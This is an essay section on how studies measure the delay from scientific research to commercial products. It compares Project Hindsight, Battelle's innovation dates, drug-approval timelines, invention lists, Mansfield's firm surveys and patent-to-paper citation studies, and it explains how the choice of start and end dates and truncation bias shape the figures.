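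A 2019 re-examination of the two studies defended Hindsight. In system after system, the events became scarcer more than five years before development began. If the time limit had cut off a large body of earlier work, one might expect the count to still be rising at the edge of the window. The re-examination also argued that a longer window would prove less than people assume. A 50-year window on the same weapons would have included the great physics of the early twentieth century, but that would not show that the basic science of the 1950s would matter as much.

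This second argument is strong, and it applies to anyone who cites old successes to support new spending. The first is weaker because Hindsight's teams stopped tracing a technology when they reached the development of the previous system, so they would have found fewer older events. They also relied on people who could remember where an idea came from, and such people would be harder to find for older events.

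### Battelle's nine innovations

The Battelle Memorial Institute, which had developed Chester Carlson's copying process, took a simpler approach in the early 1970s. It gave each innovation a start date, when it was first conceived, and an end date, when it reached what Battelle called the first realization. Klein reproduces the dates.

| Innovation | Conception | Realization | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
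| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1933 | 25 |
| Xerography | 1937 | 1959 | 22 |
| Magnetic ferrites | 1933 | 1955 | 22 |
| Hybrid small grains | 1937 | 1956 | 19 |
| Green Revolution wheat | 1950 | 1966 | 16 |
| Organophosphorus insecticides | 1934 | 1947 | 13 |
| Oral contraceptive | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |
| Video tape recorder | 1950 | 1956 | 6 |

The spans in Battelle's study average 18.2 years and range from 6 to 32. Three of the products had also appeared in TRACES, so comparing the two studies shows how the choice of start date affects the span. For magnetic ferrites, TRACES began with work on the chemistry of crystals in 1895 and ended with the first commercial use in the early 1950s, a span of nearly 60 years. Battelle's span is 22 years, and almost all of the difference comes from its decision to begin when somebody first had the product in mind.

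Klein explains the two extremes. The pacemaker met social taboos and opposition from doctors, and the Second World War drew medical resources away from it, but the most serious obstacle was probably that the electronics and materials it required did not exist in 1928. The video tape recorder needed only existing technology. On this account, the delay depends heavily on how long the idea came before the components it needed. Sketching a product 30 years too early lengthens its recorded delay but does not make it reach the market any later.

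Battelle saw no evidence that the process was getting faster, because the three most recent innovations (the pacemaker, the contraceptive pill and the new wheat, all realized in 1960 or later) took an average of 19 years. Without the pacemaker, the average falls to 12.5 years, which would suggest a marked acceleration. Nine cases are too few to establish whether the process was getting faster.

Every study that traces products back to research starts from products that succeeded. Project Hindsight's report discusses this problem in connection with the Navaho missile, which never entered service. Navaho's research programme was nonetheless one of the most prolific sources of technology for other weapons, which made it hard to define a failure. Research that has not yet led to a product may still do so, and it has no end date for measuring the delay.

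### Drugs and regulators

In medicine and a few other industries, a regulator must approve a product before anyone may sell it. The official approval date gives a fairly clear end point for measuring the delay between discovery and commercial use. In an early example, Klein reports that the pesticides the US Environmental Protection Agency registered in 1974 and 1975 had been discovered an average of 97 months earlier, or about eight years. Of those, 42 months passed between the first request for an experimental registration and full approval. The animal feeding studies, nominally two years long, took two and a half to three.

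Even when the end date is agreed, the measured delay in drug development depends heavily on the start date chosen. In *Timelines of translational science* (2017), McNamee, Walsh and Ledley studied 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2010 and 2014. They traced how the number of scientific papers on each drug's target, usually the molecule in the body that the drug acts on, grew. For 102 of the drugs, the number followed an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, exponential growth and then a levelling off. They dated the start of the technology to the beginning of the exponential growth, and considered the field established when that growth ended.

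The median start of the research was 1974. The median time from that start was 25 years to an established field, 28 years to the first clinical trial and 36 years to approval. Trials and regulatory review therefore took about the last eight years. A study that measures from the first human trial will report a delay of under a decade for drugs whose science goes back to the 1970s.

No drug in the sample won approval before its field was established. When companies began trials earlier than that, the trials and review took a median of 11.5 years, compared with 8.5 years when they waited. This fits Klein's explanation of the pacemaker, since in both cases people who started before the supporting knowledge was ready took longer to finish. However, the start date here is a statistical feature of a curve, marking when many researchers took up a subject, which may be years after the first discovery.

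The delay between research and product can vary widely depending on which research is taken as the starting point, as the Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech shows. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and the British regulator authorised the vaccine less than eleven months later. But the vaccine relied on a method of modifying messenger RNA so that the immune system tolerates it, which Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published in 2005. The delay is 15 years if counted from that publication, and 30 years if counted from 1990, when researchers first got mice to make a protein by injecting them with messenger RNA.

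### Highly cited treatments and the seventeen years

Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues used a different end date in *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008). They collected treatments that at least one study with more than 1,000 citations had reported to be effective. For each treatment, they searched for the first description, such as the paper in which a chemist had isolated or synthesised the substance. The median time from first description to the first highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years.

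The median delay was 44 years for treatments whose claimed benefits later studies contradicted or found to be smaller, and 17 years for the others. Old substances are easy to try on new diseases, so the longer delay does not mean that slow research is bad research. Chemists had known vitamin E for about 70 years when prominent studies in the 1990s suggested that it protected against heart disease, and larger trials then failed to confirm it. In such cases, the measured delay runs from the discovery of a substance to a later, mistaken idea about its benefits.

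The most quoted figure in medicine is 17 years, usually given as the time it takes for 14 per cent of research to benefit patients. It comes from Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), and it is a sum of averages. A journal takes about half a year to accept a paper and 0.6 years to print it, and it takes another 0.3 years for the paper to be entered in the databases that doctors search. For the last and longest stage, Balas and Boren looked at nine well-established procedures, such as flu vaccination, and found that the share of eligible patients receiving them rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, it takes 15.6 years for half of the patients to receive a procedure, which brings the total to 17.0 years.

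This calculation starts when a researcher submits a finished paper, so it leaves out the laboratory work and the trials. It ends at widespread use, defined as a 50% rate of use. The drug-approval figures cover nearly the opposite period, since they include the research but stop before the first ordinary patient receives a prescription. Adding the two figures together would be unreliable because they describe different treatments, and new drugs do not necessarily spread at the pace of flu vaccination in the 1990s.

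Morris, Wooding and Grant, in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), reviewed 23 papers that estimated the length of delays in medical research. They pointed out that three estimates had reached 17 years while measuring different parts of the process. One of them, a British study of heart disease research, measured the time from spending on research to gains in patients' health. Because the intervals differ, the agreement between the estimates is closer to coincidence than confirmation. Morris, Wooding and Grant found few of the 23 papers comparable and concluded that the estimates were of limited use for shortening the delay. They recommended that researchers first agree on a model of the process and on the points at which to measure it.

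A few researchers have worked forwards from the original research, which avoids the bias towards successes. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis identified 101 papers, published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, that explicitly claimed a new treatment or means of prevention was in prospect. They checked what had become of each by October 2002. Randomised trials had tested 27 of the ideas, and 19 of those had at least one positive result. Regulators had licensed five, and doctors were using one of these extensively for its licensed purpose.

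## Lists of inventions with their dates

Tracing a single weapon system back to its research took a team of experts months. Economists who wanted to compare many products instead gave each one a single date for its invention and another for its first sale, then subtracted. Anyone can repeat the subtraction, so the disputes have always been about how the compilers chose the dates and the products.

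### Oil refining and 35 other products

Enos's figure of 13 years for the photocopier comes from a table of this kind. He started with the subject of his doctoral thesis, cracking, which splits heavy oil molecules into lighter ones that will burn in a car engine. Refiners introduced nine major cracking processes between 1913 and 1950. For each, he looked for the one or two inventions that first contained the general idea, and counted the years to the first commercial plant. The median delay was 13 years.

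Two of the nine processes had two plausible origins. Two English chemists patented cracking under pressure in 1889, and around 1910 William Burton, a refinery manager at Standard Oil of Indiana, worked out which part of the crude oil to crack and how to build the equipment. The Burton process went into operation in 1913, so its delay is either 24 years or three. The Dubbs process of 1922 combined continuous cracking, an idea from 1909, with a way of recirculating the uncracked oil, from 1919, so its delay is either 13 years or three. Using the later date in both cases lowers the median delay from 13 years to 9. Enos called his selection "quite arbitrary".

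He also wanted to know whether delays follow a pattern. To bring an invention to market, somebody has to raise capital, find a plant, hire workers and win customers. If these steps take random, independent lengths of time, the total should follow a bell curve, as sums of many independent quantities tend to do. Nine processes were too few to test this, so he gathered 35 products from many industries, including the steam engine and polyester, choosing those whose dates were easy to find.

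The 35 delays had a mean of 13.6 years and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 16.3. A bell curve with those figures does not fit, because it would put about one product in five on sale before its invention. The actual delays are lopsided, with a median of only 8 years and 27 of the 35 below the mean. The fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyrocompass (56) and the cotton picker (53) together account for 39 per cent of the total years, and dropping the lamp alone cuts the mean to 11.6. The economist Edwin Mansfield, working in the same period, found a similar average of about 14 years for 12 innovations in four industries. This agreement is weak evidence, because an average of so few cases depends heavily on how many extreme ones the compiler included.

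Enos noticed that the delay seemed shorter when inventors also tried to bring their products to market than when they only published their ideas. He thought mechanical products had the shortest delays and electronic ones the longest, though he said this came from a casual look at the data.

### Doubtful starting dates

The fluorescent lamp's 79 years run from the French physicist Edmond Becquerel's work in 1859 to 1938, when General Electric and Westinghouse put the lamp on sale. According to Maclaurin's *Innovation and Capital Formation in Some American Industries* (1955), however, researchers in Europe had done the fundamental work by the late 1920s, and Maclaurin believed that General Electric could have had the lamp on the market by then. But the company was making comfortable profits from ordinary bulbs, it controlled the industry through its patents, and each of its competitors worked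 under a quota. The fluorescent lamp appeared at about the time the last basic patents on the ordinary bulb were expiring.

Engineers still had to work on the fluorescent lamp's flicker, the blackening of the tube's ends and making the lamp start at once. But on this account, General Electric's commercial strategy explains much of the delay, which was about ten years counting from the late 1920s. Maclaurin thought the same of television, which the industry could technically have introduced in 1930. Enos gives television a delay of 22 years, from 1919 to 1941. Owen Young, one of the two men who ran General Electric between the wars, said of new inventions, "Fifteen years is about the average period of probation". Maclaurin concluded that the lag between invention and innovation could not be predicted.

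Radar shows the effect of the start date most clearly. Enos dates its invention to 1922 and its first commercial use to 1935, a delay of 13 years. A later table, in the textbook chapter *How Is Science Done?*, lists delays from a month for medical X-rays to 56 years for photography. It puts radar's delay at 32 years, from 1907 to 1939. The end dates are four years apart, so 15 of the 19 extra years come from the earlier start date. The delays for other products also differ between compilers.

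| Product | One list | Another list |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Enos: 1922–1935, 13 years | *How Is Science Done?*: 1907–1939, 32 years |
| Self-winding watch | Enos: 1922–1928, 6 years | *How Is Science Done?*: 1923–1939, 16 years |
| Crease-resistant fabric | Enos: 1918–1932, 14 years | Klein: 1929–1932, 3 years |
| Cellophane | Klein: 1912–1924, 12 years | *How Is Science Done?*: 1900–1912, 12 years |
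| Nylon | Enos: 1928–1939, 11 years | *How Is Science Done?*: 1927–1939, 12 years |

The two lists give the same delay for cellophane, but one puts it on the market in the year the other gives for its invention. The entries for nylon, which one company invented, developed and sold, are almost the same in both lists.

The disagreement over crease-resistant fabric is surprising because both compilers used the same case histories, from *The Sources of Invention* (Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, 1969; first published in 1958). The book supplied 23 of the 35 products in Enos's table. Jewkes and colleagues were mainly investigating where inventions come from, rather than measuring delays. In a summary published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, they attribute more than half of their twentieth-century cases to individuals who worked on their own account or were free to follow their own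 ideas inside an institution such as a university.

Men from outside the aircraft-engine industry invented the jet engine almost simultaneously in Britain and Germany, so Enos lists it twice, with a delay of 14 years for Frank Whittle's engine and 10 for Hans von Ohain's. Jewkes was the lead author of the book that served as the main source for tables of exact dates. According to Klein, he thought that drawing too sharp a line between invention and development was as foolish as arguing over whether twilight is day or night, though he still believed the two were different.

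### Do new products arrive in bunches?

Some compilers recorded only the dates of first sale and used them to study whether important new products arrive at a steady rate. Joseph Schumpeter had argued in 1939 that industrial economies grow in waves of about fifty years, and that bursts of radical innovation set off each upswing. In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch published a list of "basic innovations", those that start new industries, and found that they clustered in the depths of depressions, in the 1880s and the 1930s. If he was right, the delay between invention and sale depends partly on how soon a depression follows the invention. An invention made in 1910 would tend to reach the market two decades later, in the next slump, while one made in 1928 would reach it within a few years.

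In 1981, John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete questioned whether the source for Mensch's list was representative and criticized how he had selected and dated the innovations. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, accepted much of this criticism after examining several other lists. Mensch had missed many innovations from the early years of the upswings, and adding them turned his narrow clusters into broad waves that ran 10 to 15 years ahead of the waves in economic growth. Clark, Freeman and Soete came to accept that innovations might cluster in certain periods, but they did not think depressions were the cause.

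Kleinknecht then pooled three lists, with 133, 158 and 170 entries. Together they contained 311 different innovations, and fewer than half of these appeared in more than one list, even though two of the three compilers had seen Mensch's list. The compilers also dated the same innovation differently. One might date the steamship from the first to make money, and another from the first to cross the Atlantic. Kleinknecht counted innovations more than once if they appeared in more than one list, as a rough way of giving more weight to those that several experts thought important. In one of the lists the rate rose from 0.9 basic innovations a year in 1861–81 to 1.8 in 1881–1901, fell to 0.8 in 1901–27 and then rose to 1.4.

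The pooled rates differ by more than chance would easily explain. But pooling does not remove errors that all three compilers share, and the economist Solomos Solomou had already objected that such counts add together innovations of very different importance. Later statistical work weakened the case for regular waves. *Breaking the waves* tested several precise definitions of clustering and found support only for the weakest, that the yearly counts vary more than they would if innovations arrived at random at a steady rate. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) fitted the counts from 1764 to 1976 with overlapping cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. A curve made from five cycles is very flexible, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

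### Are the delays getting shorter?

Many people believe that new ideas reach the market faster than they used to. In the 1960s, the figures behind this belief came from Frank Lynn, who studied 20 major innovations for the US government in 1966. Lynn split the delay into an incubation period and a development period. Incubation ran from the basic discovery until someone saw its commercial potential and put up money, and development ran from then until the product went on sale.

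| Period | Incubation (years) | Development (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Lynn's sponsors took this as confirmation that the process was getting faster, though they warned that a small number of cases could not settle it. The total fell by 23 years, but 21 of those came from incubation. Development, when a firm is working on a definite product, went from seven years to eight and then to five. So the figures are mostly evidence that firms had become quicker to notice a discovery.

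It is uncertain whether incubation became shorter after the war, because twenty innovations over three periods leave about seven in each. Lynn also found that incubation averaged 13 years for consumer products and 28 for industrial ones. It averaged 12 years when the federal government paid for development and 24 when private industry did. If the postwar group contained more consumer products or government projects, its average would fall even if incubation had not shortened for any kind of product. The period labelled 1945 to 1964 also contains nothing that entered development after 1950.

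In 1977 Klein rejected the popular view. He defended James Bright's proposition that a radical innovation usually takes more than ten years and that 25 years is not uncommon. He had also used Bright's dates for the photocopier. Klein worked in licensing, which gave him an interest in the answer, because long delays support the case for long patents. He collected 47 inventions, mostly from the case histories of Jewkes and colleagues, and reported that fewer than half of the 20 chemical ones had taken less than ten years, but his own table shows 11. The median for the 20 is 8 years, the same as in Enos's list.

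Delays can be long on average and still be shrinking, and Klein did not compare his early inventions with his late ones. His table of 20 chemical inventions allows the comparison, but the result depends on how they are sorted. The nine inventions made by 1925 have a median delay of 9 years, and the 11 later ones have a median of 6, which suggests that delays were shrinking. Sorting by the date of commercial success reverses the trend. The eight products that succeeded by 1932 have a median delay of 7 years, and the 12 that succeeded later have a median of 11.

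### Long delays that have not ended yet

The contradiction arises because the list covers a limited period. Truncation, which removed the older science from Project Hindsight, also affects lists of inventions. Suppose that inventors make four inventions every year, which go on sale after 5, 15, 25 and 35 years, so the average delay is always 20 years. In 1970 an economist lists every invention that has reached the market.

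| Year of invention | Delays that have ended by 1970 | Average delay in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20 |
| 1940 | 5, 15, 25 | 15 |
| 1950 | 5, 15 | 10 |
| 1960 | 5 | 5 |

An economist who sorted the list by date of invention would report that the delay had fallen by three-quarters in thirty years, even though it had not changed. This happens because nobody has sold the slow inventions of 1960 yet. Sorting by date of sale causes the opposite error if the list also has a starting date. The oldest invention among Klein's chemicals dates from 1902, so a product that succeeded in 1913 could show a delay of at most 11 years.

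Klein's figures for seven Monsanto projects closely resemble the invented table. The two projects conceived in 1943 took 19 and 22 years, the two from 1948 and 1950 took 7 and 10, and the three from 1963 and 1965 took 10, 10 and 6. But a project conceived in 1963 could appear in a 1977 article only if it took 14 years or less.

Enos's list can mislead in the same way. The mean delay is about 23 years for the 13 inventions from before 1900 and about 8 years for the 22 later ones. But an invention of 1922 with the cotton picker's delay of 53 years would have reached the market in 1975, long after he published. The five oldest machines in his table, three for spinning cotton and two steam engines, date from the eighteenth century and took only 4 to 11 years, which is hard to reconcile with a steady shortening of delays.

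A fairer test is to count how many inventions reached the market within a fixed period, leaving out any too recent to have had the full period. In the made-up example, one invention in four goes on sale within ten years, whatever the decade. Among Klein's chemicals, 5 of the 9 early inventions succeeded within ten years, as did 6 of the 11 later ones. In Enos's list, 7 of the 13 inventions before 1900 did so, and 15 of the 22 afterwards. This rise from 54 to 68 per cent may be real, but with so few cases, changing a couple of starting dates would remove it. On this evidence, the delay from invention to first sale did not change much in the first half of the twentieth century.

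The evidence for a later speed-up was also thin. In 1987 the National Academies' *The Sources and Rate of Technological Change in the U.S. Economy* found no sign that invention, innovation or diffusion had accelerated over the previous two decades. American patent grants, for instance, had grown by 3.7 per cent a year in the late 1960s but by only 1 per cent a year in the early 1980s. This is only indirect evidence about the delay, since firms can launch the same number of products each year whether each one took five years or fifteen to develop.

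The best recent argument that delays have shrunk concerns an earlier stage, between an invention becoming possible and someone making it. In 2026 the writer Brian Potter used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible. According to extracts in the blog (Roughly) Daily, 30 of them appeared more than a century after the earliest plausible date, and 29 of those 30 came before 1900. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years of when they would have been straightforward to make. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the example of the aeroplane, which needed a light and powerful engine. No such engine existed until about 1880, and the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 came some 15 years after the earliest feasible date.

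Potter grouped the inventions by the year they appeared, which avoids the error in the 1970 example, because an invention of 1950 could in principle have been possible since Roman times. But part of the narrowing is nearly automatic, because more and more inventions depend on recent components, and a device that needs a transistor cannot have waited for centuries. Potter also acknowledges that the dates are an AI model's best guesses, and the list stops at 1970. Electronic inventions had the shortest waits in this study, whereas Enos thought they took the longest to get from invention to market. Both could be right, because Potter measured the time before invention.

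### Inventions that nobody sold

Like the tracing studies, these tables start from successes. Enos said he had chosen the nine cracking processes for their success, and estimated that they had cost about $60 million to develop and had returned about $2,200 million. The tables leave out inventions that worked but found no buyer. Edwin Land, later famous for the instant camera, developed a way to cut headlight glare, but Maclaurin reports that Land could not interest the car industry in it.

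Leaving out inventions that never sold makes the delay look shorter than an inventor should expect. A median of 8 years means that half of the successful inventions reached the market within that time. If nine inventions in ten never sell, which is plausible given how few patented inventions sell, an inventor starting out has about one chance in twenty of making a sale within 8 years.

The history of a successful product can also leave out earlier failures. Enos gives the ballpoint pen six years, from László Bíró's invention in 1938 to its sale by an Argentine firm in 1944. But John Loud had made a ballpoint pen in 1888. It worked badly and did not succeed, and counting from it would give 56 years. For the zipper, however, Enos started from Whitcomb Judson's 1891 version, which Potter also classes as early and not very useful, and so arrived at 27 years.

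## Surveys of firms and citations from patents to papers

People who compile lists of inventions tend to choose famous ones. Economists who wanted to know how much industry gets from universities, and how soon, looked for evidence that depends less on the compiler's choices. Some asked companies about all the products they had launched over a period of years. Others counted the scientific papers that patents cite. Both methods cover ordinary products, and both tend to give short delays, mostly between six and eleven years. The delays are short in large part because of when the counting starts and stops.

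### Seventy-six companies

The economist Edwin Mansfield had earlier found an average of about 14 years between invention and first sale for 12 innovations. For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), he surveyed a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven industries. He asked research executives how many of the products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 could not have been developed, or would have been delayed by at least a year, without academic research from the 15 years before launch. For those innovations, he also asked how much time had passed between the research finding and the first sale.

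| Industry | Products that needed recent academic research | Processes that needed it | Mean years from finding to first sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 27% | 29% | 8.8 |
| Instruments | 16% | 2% | 4.2 |
| Metals | 13% | 12% | 9.8 |
| Information processing | 11% | 11% | 7.0 |
| Electrical equipment | 6% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Chemicals | 4% | 2% | 6.8 |
| Oil | 1% | 1% | too few cases |
| Mean of the industries | 11% | 9% | 7.0 |

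The firms said they could have developed a further 8 per cent of products and 6 per cent of processes without recent academic research, but only with much more time and money. The mean delay between discovery and commercial use for this group was 6.4 years.

The bottom row gives every industry the same weight, so three oil companies count for as much as 25 makers of information-processing equipment. Leaving out drugs lowers the product share from 11 to 8.5 per cent. The differences between industries are also uncertain, because only six drug firms and six metals firms took part. Firms that spent more of their revenue on research relied more on academic findings. After Mansfield controlled for this, the differences in product share between industries were no longer statistically significant.

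The figures are executives' estimates. Some firms could give only approximate dates, and Mansfield obtained some answers after "considerable discussion and negotiation". He still thought the averages were reasonably accurate, and put the standard error of the seven-year mean at about 0.6 years.

### Why the delay came out at seven years

A research finding normally comes before the invention that uses it, so a delay counted from the finding should be longer than one counted from the invention. Yet Mansfield's seven-year delay from the finding is only half his earlier figure for the delay from invention. The products and firms were different, but two of his rules also lowered the seven-year figure.

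Mansfield left out any research more than 15 years old at the time of the launch. If the real delays were spread evenly between zero and 30 years, they would average 15 years, but this rule would remove the longer half and the rest would average 7.5. His mean of seven years is therefore consistent both with long delays being rare and with delays of 20 or 30 years being as common as delays of five.

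Mansfield set the 15-year limit because the effects of older science are hard to measure and may be a poor guide to the present. He also wanted to calculate a rate of return, in which distant benefits count for very little. At an interest rate of 20 per cent, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth about three cents today. But he noted that some people in the drug industry thought 15 years was too short. The median of 36 years from the start of research on a drug's target to approval supports their view, although Mansfield's drug firms reported a delay of only 8.8 years.

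His other rule was to count from the most recent finding when a product drew on several. If a firm launched an instrument in 1983 using results from 1969, 1974 and 1979, the delay was four years, although the oldest result was 14 years old. This is a sensible way to measure how quickly a firm acts once it has all the findings it needs. TRACES followed each strand of research back as far as it went, so it would have given the same instrument a much longer history.

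Mansfield was somewhat reassured by an earlier study that had no 15-year limit. In 1976 the consultants Gellman Associates reported to the National Science Foundation that innovations from 1953 to 1973 that came out of academic research had taken an average of 7.2 years. This agrees with Mansfield's result but is weaker support than it appears, because Gellman counted only innovations that began as inventions conceived at universities. An invention is already well on the way to being a product, so the delay after it ought to be short. These innovations were also few, making up about 7 per cent of the 121 American innovations in Mansfield's seven industries, or eight or nine cases, though the 7.2-year average covered other industries too.

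Mansfield surveyed only major firms, which probably made his average delay too long. Among the firms he surveyed, the delay grew by about 0.38 years for each extra billion dollars of annual sales. On that estimate, a firm with sales of $10 billion took over three years longer than a firm with sales of $1 billion. In Gellman's data, firms with fewer than 100 employees carried out almost 60 per cent of the innovations that came from academic research and about 20 per cent of the others. Some of these small firms had probably been founded to sell a particular piece of university work. Including such firms might have cut Mansfield's average by a year or two, whereas the 15-year limit could have excluded delays of several decades.

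### The seven years in the federal budget

Mansfield used the delay to estimate what society earns on its spending on academic research. Let C be one year's spending and X the yearly benefit from the products and processes it leads to. He assumed that the benefits begin seven years after the research. He also assumed that they last eight years, because industry would by then have got there without the universities. (The firms themselves had guessed at least nine years.) The rate of return is the interest rate i that makes the two sides equal:

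X × [1/(1+i)⁷ + 1/(1+i)⁸ + … + 1/(1+i)¹⁴] = C

He estimated a return of 28 per cent a year, which implies a yearly benefit of about 1.4 times the yearly spending. The estimate depends heavily on the delay. If the same benefits began after 14 years instead of seven, the return would be only about 15 per cent.

The administration of George H. W. Bush cited the 28 per cent estimate in two budgets to argue for more spending on basic research. The House science committee then asked the Congressional Budget Office to examine the estimate. Webre (1993), in *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, found the method generally sensible and often cautious. He thought the true return was probably high, but that 28 per cent was better read as an order of magnitude.

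Webre thought the 15-year limit was unsuited to basic research. He gave the example of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator then under construction in Texas, which few of its own advocates expected to produce commercial results within 15 years. He also thought the central question was very subjective, because executives had to judge how much later a product would have appeared without certain research, and research is notoriously hard to schedule. He suspected that slightly different wording would have brought the 11 per cent closer to the lower figures in earlier studies.

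In follow-up work, Mansfield asked 66 firms to name the academics who had contributed most to their products of the 1980s, then surveyed the 321 people they named. Most worked in applied fields such as engineering, computer science and chemistry. Webre concluded that the 28 per cent might be better described as the return on applied academic science. The seven years might likewise be better described as the delay for applied academic science.

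*The benefits from publicly funded research* (Martin and Tang, 2007), a British review, points out that an early assessment captures only the benefits that arrive quickly. If governments allocate money on the basis of that assessment, they will favour the fields that produce benefits soonest.

### An update and a German survey

Mansfield repeated the survey for 1986 to 1994, with 77 firms and with the machinery industry in place of oil. In a short update with the same main title, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1998) calls the overall results "very similar" to those of the first survey. Martin and Tang interpret the results more strongly, as showing that a growing share of innovations depended on academic research and that the delay was getting shorter.

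If the second average was as precise as the first, sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to about 1.7 years between them, so a shortening would need to be larger than that to be convincing. The second survey also replaced the oil firms with machinery firms. The oil firms had supplied no usable delay in the first survey, so the machinery firms could add a new number to the average. If they moved quickly, the average would fall even if no firm had become faster.

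In *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany*, Beise and Stahl asked about 2,300 German manufacturers almost the same question as Mansfield in 1996. Just under 9 per cent of the firms that had innovated reported at least one innovation that, without recent public research, they could not have developed or would have developed at least a year later. In industries that spend heavily on research, the share was 16 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with Mansfield's 11 per cent, because he counted products and Beise and Stahl counted firms. A firm with forty new products, only one of which depended on public research, would count in full in the German figure.

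Sales allow a better comparison. Products that depended on public research brought in less than 5 per cent of the German firms' revenue from new products, and new products made up about a third of their total revenue. That comes to less than 2 per cent of total sales, against 3 per cent in Mansfield's first survey. Beise and Stahl warned that their figure was probably too low, because a firm that copies a rival's product may not know that the original depended on public research.

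The German survey also left the word "recent" undefined, and included it only to stop respondents from reasoning that all radio equipment depends on Maxwell's equations. Its questions covered whether public research had mattered, how much the resulting products sold and which institutions had helped. It therefore supports Mansfield's finding about the share of innovations, but neither supports nor weakens his finding about the delay. Gellman's figures for Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom are better support for the delay, because their average was not significantly different from the American one.

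### From a paper to a patent

Surveys depend on the memory of research managers, who may not know where an idea came from. Patents provide a written record. Applicants in the United States must tell the patent office about any earlier work they know of that bears on their claims, and examiners add their own references. Most references are to other patents, but some are to scientific papers.

References to papers in patents are often abbreviated and sometimes misspelled, so researchers use software to compare the author, journal, year, page numbers and title with a database of papers, and keep the matches that seem good enough. Recently, researchers have also looked for references in the body of the patent, where inventors describe the background to their idea. They measure the delay as the number of years between the paper's publication and the inventor's patent application.

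Studies of citations from patents to papers measure the delay only up to the patent application. For the photocopier, such a study would have stopped counting in 1937, 12 years before the first sale.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, published the largest study of this kind in *Science* in 2017. It covers indirect links as well as direct ones, and combines nearly 5 million American patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013. According to *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), an article from the school, they measured how many citations separated each paper from the nearest patent. A paper that a patent cites is at distance one, a paper that a patent reaches only through another paper is at distance two, and so on. For example, biologists found a heat-loving microbe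 in Yellowstone National Park, and a protein from it later helped others develop tools for cloning genes. If a patent cites a paper on the protein, and that paper cites the one on the microbe, the microbe paper is at distance two.

Of the papers that had been cited at least once, 80 per cent were connected to a later patent through citations, and 61 per cent of patents were connected to an earlier paper. Connected papers were typically two to four citations away from a patent, and connected patents were typically the same distance from a paper. Patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science cited papers most often, and patents for products such as locks and envelopes cited them least often. Patents rarely cited mathematics papers directly, but many mathematics papers were connected to patents through papers in other fields.

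An average of about six years passed between a paper and a patent application that cited it directly. Indirect links usually took less than 20 years. Jones concluded that discoveries pay off in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future". This is optimistic, because the measured delay ends at the patent application, when the invention may not have earned any money. The method also follows the shortest chain of citations, and the research that mattered most to the inventor may lie on a longer one.

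### Six years after what?

Citation studies measure several different delays, and sometimes report the same number for different ones. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, studied biomedical papers cited by American patents and found that the patent citations came a median of six years after citations by other scientists. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found a delay of six years, but they counted from a paper's publication, which comes before other scientists cite it. Counted from publication, the delay in Ke's sample would be more than six years. Ke also found little overlap between the papers that scientists cited most and those that patents cited most, and some papers that received few or no patent citations for years and then received many.

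Other delays come out short because they are the most frequent delay rather than the mean, which can be much longer. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) used the most frequent delay to measure how quickly scientific papers by American universities and firms drew on one another. It was about three years both between universities and between universities and firms. Between firms, it was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 for technology. If ten citations arrive after 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 23 years, the most frequent delay is three years and the mean is seven.

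The figures in the study by Adams and colleagues can still be compared with one another, because they all use the same kind of average. Scientists in companies seem to pick up university findings about as quickly as scientists in other universities do. If so, delays in hearing about findings probably explain little of the time between a paper and a patent, at least in firms whose staff publish papers. This may not be true of design engineers, since those in Project Hindsight relied heavily on what they had learned as undergraduates.

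### Are citation delays getting longer?

Hancheng Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, examined patents that cite research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design better ways of using them. Patents had cited about a fifth of the papers from the field's leading conferences and journals, a high rate compared with science as a whole. But the mean delay between paper and patent was 10.5 years, and it had been growing. One might have expected a short and shrinking delay in a young field whose results are often working software.

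Part of the growth in the average delay may come from the age of the field. Suppose that researchers began publishing in 1980, with the same number of papers every year, and that inventors are equally likely to cite any paper up to 20 years old. Patents from 1990 can cite only papers from the past ten years, so the average delay is five years. Patents from 2000 can cite papers from the past 20 years, so the average delay is ten years, even though inventors choose papers in the same way.

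A boom in publishing instead shortens the measured delay, because it fills the pool with recent papers. Publishing on human-computer interaction has boomed, so the longer delay in that field may well be real. As with the lists of inventions, a fairer test would be the share of each year's papers that a patent cited within ten years.

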